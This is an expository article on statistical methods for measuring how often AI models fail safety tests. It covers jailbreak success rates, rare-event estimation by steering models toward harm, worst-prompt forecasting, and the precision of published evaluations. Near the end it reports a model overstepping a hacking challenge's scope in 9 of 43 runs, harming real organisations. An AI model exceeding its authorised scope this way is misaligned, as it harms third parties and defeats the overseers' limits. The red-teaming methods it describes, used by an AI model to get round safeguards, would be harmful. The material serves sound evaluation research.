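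Requiring the model to fail again differs from running the judge again on the same answer. As k grows, the share of prompts for which all k responses are unsafe approaches the share that always fail. This helps an engineer decide what to debug, because a failure that always recurs is easier to study. But as an estimate of risk, it leaves out all of model A's failures, which are as frequent as model B's.

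### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. This means specifying what counts as success, which requests the attacker might make, what resources the attacker has and how to combine several tries into one result. The second, measurement validity, requires that the test measure those probabilities accurately.

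They illustrate the first condition with a published comparison in which a new attack had a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat and an older one had 31%. The comparison used the most promising of 392 responses to each request for the new attack, but only one response to each request for the older attack. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so these two rates can't show whether the new attack is better.

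Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the comparison with 100 requests, two Llama 2 models and 49 responses at each of 49 decoding settings. The mean success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had often succeeded did so less often, and more of those that had almost never succeeded occasionally succeeded.

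An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the rest never do. At a higher temperature, those 20 succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 succeed 5% of the time. The mean rate is 20% at both temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rises from 20% to about 94%. Depending on the rule, an evaluator could report that temperature has no effect on safety or a very large one.

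Their next experiment sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 attacks on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports an any-of-n rate for a new attack should show that the attack beats simply repeating the plain request. This is sensible, but the 83% may overstate how easily the model does real harm. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and temperature 2.0 can produce nonsense that a judge mislabels.

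The second condition can fail even if both tests use the same requests, rule and judge. In one of their examples, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each kind of attack.

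They also point out that red teaming, in which people look for ways to make a system misbehave, doesn't have to measure a failure rate. One confirmed failure in many tries proves the failure is possible, and a developer can start fixing it without knowing how often it occurs.

### Matching the rule to the use

When independent users each ask once, the mean failure rate is the quantity to measure. Multiplying it by the number of requests gives the expected number of unsafe responses, whether the failures resemble model A's or model B's.

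For a persistent user, the appropriate measure is the any-of-n rate, calculated for each request and then averaged, with n set to the number of tries that user would make. People differ in how many times they try. Suppose a request fails 1% of the time, and that 90% of the people who want the unsafe answer try once, 9% try ten times and 1% try a thousand times. About 2.8% of them get the answer. The most persistent 1% make up more than a third of those who succeed, so limiting the number of tries per person could prevent many of the failures. This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which may not hold if the user continues the same conversation after a refusal.

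A majority vote suits a product that itself generates several responses and acts on the majority. If the product gives a single response, the vote understates low failure rates and overstates high ones. With five responses, a 60% chance of failure per response becomes a 68% chance that the majority fail.

For a long-running agent, the relevant run may be a whole year of work. If an office assistant has a 0.1% chance of leaking private information on each task and does 5,000 varied tasks a year, it has a 99.3% chance of at least one leak that year. That probability is the figure to use if a single leak would be a disaster. If each leak does limited damage, the expected number of leaks, five a year, is more informative.

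It also matters whether the agent keeps doing the same task. Suppose a company gives each of the 100 tasks from the earlier example to a separate agent, which repeats it once a day. If the agents behave like model A, about 63 would fail at least once in 100 days. If they behave like model B, one agent would fail every day and the others never would. The company would probably notice and stop that agent within days, so model B might cause much less harm in practice than you would expect from its mean failure rate.

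*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) applies an any-of-5 rule to office agents, so an agent fails a task if it commits a safety violation in any of five attempts. The 110 tasks are ordinary requests with a hidden risk, such as scheduling a meeting about an employee's departure without revealing it in a shared calendar. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.3% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 62.7%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 76.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90.9%.

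Gemini looks safer than DeepSeek if a task counts as failed after one failure in five attempts, but less safe if all five attempts must fail. Gemini broke the rules in all five attempts on 53.6% of tasks, and DeepSeek did so on 48.2%. Either model could have the lower mean failure rate, since Gemini's could be from 58% to 72% and DeepSeek's from 57% to 82%.

Li, Luu and colleagues state that their main measure is not the likelihood of an unsafe action. For GPT-6 Astra, the mean rate could be anywhere from 5.5% to 27.3%. Even the mean would not be the rate for everyday office work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed.

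## How can failures too rare for random sampling be measured?

Five attempts per task are enough for BARC-Bench because the agents it tests fail often. If an agent failed disastrously once in a million tasks, the benchmark's 550 attempts would have about a 0.06% chance of including a failure. A company whose agents did ten million tasks a year would still have about ten disasters a year. Evaluators can use other methods to measure such rare failures, but each method relies on an assumption in place of some of the runs that random sampling would need.

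### What zero failures show

Suppose an evaluator does n independent runs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out every rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate still possible is the one that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. A test with 1,000 runs and no failures is therefore consistent with any failure rate up to about 0.3%.

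| Rate to rule out | Runs needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

The 3/n limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, since the true rate may be zero. With one failure in n runs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so an evaluator who sees one failure in 300 runs can claim only that the rate is below 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the runs reflect the conditions of use and that the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Repeating prompts tightens the limit only for those prompts. Suppose a model gives 10,000 safe responses, 100 to each of 100 prompts. By the rule, its average failure rate on those prompts is below 0.03%. But prompts that always fail could still make up almost 3% of what people ask, because the evaluator tried only 100 different prompts.

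Measuring a failure rate takes far more runs than putting an upper limit on it. To get within about 20% of the true rate at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 100 failures, which means about 100 million runs if the rate is one in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common certain behaviours are under realistic prompts, also loses resolution as events become rare.

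### Searching for dangerous starts

Uesato and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2018 by testing five trained agents on their simulated humanoid. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes that began from random poses. Training had taken just under 300,000 episodes, and an evaluator would have needed more than that to have a 95% chance of seeing a single fall.

They trained a neural network to predict, from the starting pose, how likely the agent was to fall. The finished agent fell too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from earlier stages of training, when the agent was weaker and often had random noise in its actions. They then drew 10,000 random poses and started the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this with new poses until the agent fell. This took the median agent about 33 episodes. The expected search time dropped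 from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

A simpler search restarts the agent from poses that made it fall during training. This search typically took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found none for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to cope with all of those poses.

The search picks the worst of 10,000 poses each time, so an evaluator who reported its one fall in 33 episodes as a 3% failure rate would overstate the rate by a factor of more than 3,000. The search proves that the agent can fall and gives engineers a case to study, but it doesn't measure how often falls happen.

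### Turning a search into a rate

Importance sampling corrects for the choice of dangerous starts. The evaluator draws starts from a distribution Q, in which failures are common, instead of the distribution D that the agent will encounter in use. Each failure then gets a weight:

w(x) = D(x) / Q(x)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. If Q produces a start 50 times as often as D does, a failure from that start counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

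Suppose 1% of starts are hard, and an agent fails from a hard start once in 1,000 tries and never from any other. Its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. An evaluator makes half of the starts hard and runs 100,000 episodes, of which about 50 fail. The unweighted rate is 0.05%, 50 times too high, so the evaluator gives each hard start a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The 50 failures then count as one, and the estimate is 1 in 100,000. Random starts would also have produced one failure on average, but an estimate from about 50 failures is much less noisy.

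The weighted estimate is unbiased for any Q that can produce every start from which the agent might fail, but a badly chosen Q makes it noisier. If the failure predictor overlooks some kind of dangerous start, Q will rarely produce it. Most tests will then miss those failures and underestimate the rate, while an occasional test will include one with a very large weight and greatly overestimate it.

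Uesato and colleagues counted the episodes needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value. For the humanoid, they needed 510,000 with random poses and 15,000 with importance sampling, a 34-fold reduction. For the simulated car, the numbers were 11,000 and 750. Both reductions are much smaller than the 3,100-fold reduction for finding a fall, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure the agent has, while a search can stop at the first one.

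They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the versions, so it gave no way to choose between them. Using the weighted tests, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so the latest version was not a safe default.

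This approach depends on weaker agents failing in ways related to the finished agent's failures. If late training removed the old failures but introduced a new kind, the predictor could direct the test away from it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside the weighted one and using the random result if it includes several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. Running both helps when the predictor is poor and failures are fairly common, but a new kind of failure could be too rare for either test to catch.

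### Sampling from a less safe model

With a language model, a failure can be rare even when the prompt stays the same. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the prompt fixed and change the model. They sample responses from a less safe version and give each harmful response x the weight

w(x) = P_original(x) / P_altered(x)

The probability of a response under each of the two versions of the model is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate both probabilities by running the finished response through each version.

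To make the altered version, Angell and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference gave them a direction associated with refusal, which they partly removed. The altered version can also mix in some of the original's token probabilities, which ensures that it can produce anything the original can. Generation can also switch to the original after the first few tokens, and the weight then stops changing because both versions assign the same probabilities. They chose the strength of these adjustments in a trial on 10% of the requests.

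In the following invented example, a model can respond harmfully to one request in two ways. It can agree to help immediately, or it can begin to refuse and then help anyway.

| Harmful response | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees immediately | 0.005% | 25% | 0.0002 |
| Begins to refuse, then helps | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.5 |

The true overall failure probability is 0.01%. If an evaluator draws 500 responses from the altered model, about 125 will be failures of the first kind. Each is weighted as 0.0002 of a failure, so together they count as 0.025. Dividing by 500 gives 0.005%, the correct rate for that kind. Without the weights, the measured rate would be 25%, which is 2,500 times the true overall probability.

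About 95% of such tests will contain no responses of the other kind, so the evaluator will report 0.005%, half of the true probability. The remaining 5% will usually contain one, and its weight of 0.5 will raise the estimate to about 0.105%, roughly ten times the true probability. The average over many tests is exactly 0.01%, but almost no single test gives an estimate close to that. The typical test also appears more precise than it is, because its 125 failures all have equal weights.

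Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with ordinary sampling on the 313 harmful requests, using 10,000 ordinary responses to each. Most of the estimates matched, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They report that 500 responses from importance sampling are enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary responses would have a 5% chance of including such a failure. The method also worked for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and for made-up facts. The saving was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

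This comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 ordinary responses, and Angell and colleagues left out the requests that had no failures. Requests that happened to fail more often than their true rate were more likely to be kept, so the measured rates were too high on average. Even ten failures in 10,000 responses are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.048% to 0.18%. Their rewording experiment includes estimates near one in ten million, and one of five in a trillion for Phi-4, which are far too low for 10,000 responses to confirm.

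The method requires access to a model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models. It also doesn't correct for a judge's false alarms, which inflate the lowest failure rates most.

Long responses make the weights less stable. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that small differences at each token multiply over the whole response. If the original model gives every token a probability 2% higher than the altered model does, the weight of a 300-token response is about 380. Switching to the original model early in the response limits this effect, but it helps only if the first few tokens largely determine whether the response is harmful. An agent might not make its harmful choice until the fortieth command. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering.

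### What other groups found

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reran Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B. They tested requests from three categories, with 1,024 responses per estimate and five seeds. They then compared the average estimates with rates from 10,000 ordinary responses. The last column shows their own method.

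| Category | Ordinary sampling | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The importance-sampling estimates were off by 31% to 129%, but the altered model in these runs was hardly less safe than the original. It gave harmful responses 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of the time, so sampling from it could reduce the number of samples needed by very little. The result is good evidence that the method is hard to set up, but weak evidence against a well-tuned version. The failures also weren't very rare, since 1,024 ordinary responses would have included about 27 in the first category and 39 in the second.

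A weighted ensemble samples from the original model instead of an altered one. The software starts many responses, pauses them at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies responses in the groups that seem most likely to fail and drops some from the others, keeping each group's total weight the same. Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished responses are refusing and 2 are starting to comply. The software might continue with 50 of each, giving each refusing response a weight of 0.0196 and each complying one a weight of 0.0004. The evaluator then estimates the failure rate by adding up the weights of the responses that turn out harmful. The estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it noisy.

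Liu and colleagues tried this on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 tries. With their best ways of forming groups, the average of 40 estimates was within 1% to 4% of the true rate. But single estimates had a standard deviation of at least 0.0020%, larger than the true rate of 0.00124%. The same number of ordinary samples would give about 0.0029%, so the best version needed roughly half as many samples for the same precision. Angell and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 0.0037%, worse than ordinary sampling.

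The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues collected samples for a strict definition of toxicity, then reused them for a broader one that covered 0.029% of the stories. The ensemble's estimates stayed close to this figure, while Angell and colleagues' method gave 0.012%. The altered model had produced mainly the most toxic stories and too few of the milder ones. An evaluator who broadens the definition of harm should therefore draw new samples from a model altered for the new definition.

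Yang and colleagues train the altered model instead of adjusting its internal activity. Their training makes the failure more common but limits this increase when the weights become unstable. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, such as whether particular tokens appeared in a text. Some of these events were as rare as one in a billion. For those rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the computation used for training.

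The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, 95% of the estimates for these rare events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That could be precise enough to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not to compare two similar models. Yang and colleagues tested models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Checking whether an output contains a token is also much easier than checking whether it is harmful.

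They also point out that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the failure in order to tune the altered model. Examples are easy to get for harmful requests, because weakening a model's refusals produces many. But a developer who worries that an agent might secretly copy its own weights may have no example to start from.

Some methods tend to err in one direction. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied small models that decode greedily, so whether a rare output occurs depends only on the input. Methods that searched for inputs that produce the rare output often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombined parts of the model's internal activity avoided this but tended to overestimate. It did best when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates, while a newer method often did best when both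 errors counted about equally. For a release decision, a method that tends to overestimate may be the better choice. A zero from a failed search is especially misleading because the 3/n rule doesn't apply to inputs that weren't drawn at random from the conditions of use.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In a 2026 forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a less safe model without calculating weights for its responses. They create a series of models between Qwen 3 4B and a version with its refusal direction removed. At each token, they blend the logits of the two:

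blended logit = α × original + (1 − α) × altered

The parameter α sets how close the model is to the original, with α = 0 giving the altered model and α = 1 the original. The procedure starts near the original and lowers α in steps of 0.05, drawing ten responses each time, until at least half comply with the harmful request. It then goes back towards the original, drawing up to 100 responses at each step, until none comply. On a logarithmic scale, the compliance rates fall roughly along a straight line, and extending that line to α = 1 gives an estimate of the original model's compliance rate.

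Suppose a model complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7. The rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so the line predicts a rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, at α = 1. The evaluator can make this estimate without seeing the original model fail.

There is some reason to expect a straight line if one token decides between refusing and complying, because the gap between their logits changes linearly with α, and the logarithm of a small compliance probability follows that gap almost exactly. But a response contains many tokens, and a model may have several ways to fail. If the same model also had a failure unrelated to refusal that occurred 0.01% of the time at every α, an evaluator sampling 100 responses per step would almost never see it. The line would still predict 0.001%, while the true rate at α = 1 would be 0.011%. The estimate could also be too high if compliance dropped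 more steeply close to the original model. Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight line is an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere.

The 30-fold saving in the title is for ranking prompts, not for estimating rates accurately. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. They tested how well each method separated the requests the model answered at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answered. A method that overestimated every rate 1,000-fold could still get a perfect score if it put the requests in the right order. Such a ranking helps decide which prompts to examine more closely, but a release decision may need the rates themselves.

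The extrapolation also beat importance sampling on this test, but the importance sampling drew from the fully altered model, without the mixing and early handover that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights stable. The comparison covered only one model with 4 billion parameters and 200 requests, so it doesn't settle which method is better. Extrapolation is more practical for agents and long conversations because it needs only a pass or fail for each run and has no weights to multiply.

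### Forecasting the worst prompt in a deployment

Exact failure probabilities for every prompt in a benchmark would not cover prompts outside it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the highest failure probability among the many prompts a model will receive in use from a much smaller test set.

Jones and colleagues first estimate the failure probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts.

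Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻². The exponent halves from −4 to −2 when the number of prompts increases tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a failure probability of about 10⁻¹, or 10%, and the worst of 100,000 will have about 10⁻⁰·⁵, or 32%. A developer could therefore infer from 1,000 mostly safe prompts that a larger deployment will probably include a dangerous one.

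Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with prompts asking for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that scores follow a bell curve, was too low 72% of the time.

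The errors averaged 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% figure describe the same forecasts, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets gave better forecasts, as expected for a line fitted to only ten points.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues saved computing time by calculating the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This underestimates the probability of a harmful answer because it misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts of whether the worst prompt would produce answers containing the term more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. Angell and colleagues propose using their own estimates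 instead of the probability of a fixed sentence.

The forecast requires test prompts from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and a tail that stays straight beyond the test data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how each requirement can fail. If the tail curves, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test set is missing a rare kind of prompt, the forecast will be too low. In the last example, suppose one prompt in 20,000 uses a trick that always works. The 1,000 test prompts have only a 5% chance of including one, but 100,000 prompts in use would include about five. The forecast for the worst prompt would be 32%, but the true figure would be 100%.

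Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability, across prompts, that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low, but given these results, a developer can't assume that the method errs on the side of caution.

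The deployment set that produced the eleven failures was only a few times larger than the test set. Jones and colleagues forecast failures for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they tested, but a popular chatbot may receive a million times as many as its evaluators tested. Attackers also change their prompts in response to refusals, which breaks the assumption that test prompts resemble later ones.

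Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large stand-in for deployment, then penalised the model for errors in the forecast. They blocked changes that would improve the forecast by making a prompt riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new prompts. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error for one small model by a median factor of 3.3. Developers would still have to check the forecast on kinds of prompts that the training didn't cover, where the model's failures could remain unpredictable.

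## How should runs be divided, and what do published evaluations report?

Most published safety tests measure failures common enough to appear in a few hundred runs. Evaluators can estimate the rates of these failures by counting, but they still have to decide how to divide their runs among prompts. With 1,000 runs, they could test 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each. Both designs give the same mean rate on average, but the second can easily have twice the margin of error.

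### More prompts or more repeats

Suppose an evaluator draws m prompts at random and collects k responses to each. The variance of the measured mean rate is

V_b / m + V_w / (mk)

and its square root is the standard error. V_b, the between-prompt variance, measures how much the failure probability differs from one prompt to another. V_w, the within-prompt variance, measures the chance that remains when the prompt stays the same. If prompt i fails with probability pᵢ, V_w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the mean rate.

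A benchmark in which one prompt in nine fails 45% of the time and the others never fail has a mean failure rate of 5%, with V_b = 0.02 and V_w = 0.0275.

| Prompts | Responses to each | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.7 points |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. Repeating the same prompts shrinks only the second term of the formula, while adding new prompts shrinks both. With 100 prompts, the standard error therefore never falls below 1.4 points, however many times each prompt is repeated.

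An evaluator who treats ten responses to each of 100 prompts as 1,000 independent results will calculate a standard error of 0.7 points instead of the correct 1.5. Those 1,000 responses estimate the mean about as precisely as asking 209 prompts once each. The simplest way to avoid the mistake is to average the responses to each prompt, take the standard deviation of those 100 averages and divide it by the square root of 100.

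The correct standard error also depends on whether the claim is about a benchmark's fixed list of items or the wider population of similar items, a distinction NIST makes. It is 1.5 points for a claim about prompts of this kind, but only 0.5 points for a claim about these 100 prompts alone, because the first term, which contains V_b, then drops out of the formula.

Repeats are more useful for studying individual prompts. In the example, sampling one response per prompt finds 45% of the prompts that can fail, while sampling ten finds 99.7% and gives a rough idea of how often each one fails. An evaluator who wants both the mean and information about individual prompts can send each prompt in a large set once, calculate the mean from those responses, and then repeat only the prompts that failed. The mean should exclude the repeats because they come from prompts chosen for failing.

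Evaluators also need at least two responses per prompt to estimate the two variances separately, which is a good reason to follow the NAAIMES advice to run several trials per item. The gain in precision is modest, though. A second response to each of 100 prompts lowers the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.8, whereas adding 100 new prompts would lower it to 1.5.

New prompts usually cost more than repeats because someone has to write and check them. If adding a prompt costs c times as much as collecting one response, the most precise test for a given budget has about

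k = √(c × V_w / V_b)

responses per prompt. With the example's variances, that is one response if c is 1 and about 12 if c is 100.

### Wordings and training seeds

Rewording adds another level. With m requests, f wordings of each request and k responses to each wording, the variance becomes

V_r / m + V_f / (mf) + V_w / (mfk)

where V_r is the variance between requests and V_f is the variance between wordings of the same request. Suppose the 0.02 in the example consists of 0.015 from requests and 0.005 from wordings. Ten responses to one wording of each of 100 requests give a standard error of 1.5 points, and one response to each of ten wordings gives 1.4. The number of requests still limits the precision, so a benchmark with ten wordings of each of 50 requests should count as 50 requests and not as 500 prompts.

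To draw conclusions about a training method, researchers also have to add V_s / s, where s is the number of agents they trained and V_s is the variance between those agents. The catastrophe rates of Tetteh and Fleming's ten standard agents on the hardest roads had a standard deviation of 12.2 percentage points, or about 10 after removing the sampling noise from testing each agent on only 50 episodes.

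The average over those ten agents has a standard error of 3.9 points. Testing each agent for 5,000 episodes instead of 50 would lower it only to about 3.3. Training 20 agents and testing each for 25 episodes would lower it to 3.1, with the same 500 test episodes in total. These figures assume that each agent drives a separately drawn set of roads. If all the agents drive the same roads, neither change removes the error from the choice of roads.

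### Intervals for rates near zero

The usual 95% interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when failures are few. With one failure in 100 runs, it extends from −1% to 3%. With no failures, its width is zero. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of no failures, so the interval excludes the true rate at least 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

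The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate p instead of from the measured rate r. It keeps every p for which

(r − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / n

One failure in 100 runs gives an interval from 0.2% to 5.4%, and no failures gives one from zero to 3.7%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is more cautious. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one, or of one at least as low, would be below 2.5%. For no failures in 100 runs, its upper limit is 3.6%. The 3/n rule gives 3% because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

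Both intervals assume independent runs. For a test with repeats, an evaluator can use the equivalent number of single prompts as the sample size, such as the 209 in the example. If there were no failures, the evaluator can't calculate that number from the results, and the cautious choice is to count prompts instead of responses.

### Benchmarks of a few hundred prompts

Published comparisons often use too few prompts to support the differences they claim. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the common sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts. Some studies use subsets of just 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, and many don't properly explain how they chose them.

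If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Lower rates have narrower intervals, but those intervals are wider relative to the rate itself. Eight failures in 150 prompts give a Wilson interval from 2.7% to 10.2%, and two in 40 give one from 1.4% to 16.5%. At such low rates, one model could fail twice as often as another without a test of either size detecting the difference.

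Beyer and colleagues note that papers rarely include error bars. A 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues did include them, but Beyer and colleagues calculate that its key results would have been inconclusive on public benchmarks alone. Widely used sets such as AdvBench, for harmful requests, and XSTest, for harmless requests that look harmful, mainly contain prompts with a very repetitive structure. The variance formula assumes independently drawn prompts, so near-duplicates, like repeated runs of the same prompt, reduce uncertainty less than the same number of independent prompts would.

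Computing requirements explain part of the problem. An automated attack called GCG searches for text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. With default settings, it needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model's calculations) for every prompt. Generating another 500-token response and a verdict of the same length takes only about 1,000. If every pass takes the same amount of computation and the example's variances apply, the best design would sample about 19 responses to each attacked prompt, while the standard procedure samples one.

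Some variation comes from software details that sampling formulas don't account for. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack against Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable set-ups. It succeeded on 77% of requests with Meta's conversation formatting and 85% with the default formatting in Hugging Face's software. The rate was 71% when they stored the model's numbers at lower precision, and 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions before the user's text.

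They report these rates without error bars. If each set-up had 100 separately drawn prompts, the gap between 77% and 85% would be about 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance. The drop to 47% would be too large for chance to plausibly explain.

Beyer and colleagues accept that small tests can serve as a proof of concept, and that many academics can't afford larger ones. They propose that each benchmark include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. A shared subset would at least let others compare results without rerunning every earlier method.

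### What developers and institutes report

*Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic's main broad test of the model's behaviour, which consisted of 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, or two sessions per scenario. Two sessions per scenario is the best number if writing a scenario takes about three times the resources of running a session and the variances match those in the example.

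Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

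The next table compares these tests with three earlier ones: Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 with planted instructions, the office tasks of BARC-Bench, and Zhou and colleagues' test of wordings. The last column gives the standard error each design would have at the example's 5% rate and variances, if different wordings count as repeats. The tests' actual rates and variances differ from the example's.

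| Evaluation | Scenarios or requests | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions, Claude Opus 5 | 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 2.2 points |
| Behaviour test, Claude Mythos Preview | about 1,150 | 2 | 2,300 | 0.5 points |
| Hacking challenge, Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 43 | 43 | 14.4 points |
| BARC-Bench | 110 | 5 | 550 | 1.5 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | 370 | 5 wordings, once each | 1,850 | 0.8 points |

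The first design uses 8,000 runs but is no more precise than asking 100 prompts once each. It is partly meant to show what a persistent attacker could do with 200 attempts at each scenario. But Anthropic also reported that 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and that figure needs an error bar based on scenarios rather than individual attempts.

The published numbers are enough to calculate a range for the standard error based on scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Treating all attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.08 points. The scenario-based standard error is 0.13 points if the successes were spread as evenly as possible across those 13 scenarios, and 0.4 points if one scenario had 33 of them.

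*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied about the system card, reports a success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, also with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.15-point gap between the two models is about as large as the smallest possible standard error for Opus 5 alone. The gap is therefore weak evidence that one model resists planted instructions better than the other, even if both tests used the same scenarios and safeguards.

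Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs of the hacking challenge, which gives a Wilson interval of 11% to 35%. The interval applies only to this challenge under these conditions. Another thousand runs would narrow it but wouldn't show how the model behaves in other challenges. In its passage on the test, Anthropic mentions the open internet connection and the disabled safeguards, but not the temperature, the reasoning effort or an interval. Zhou and colleagues published their temperature, token limit, wordings and confidence intervals.

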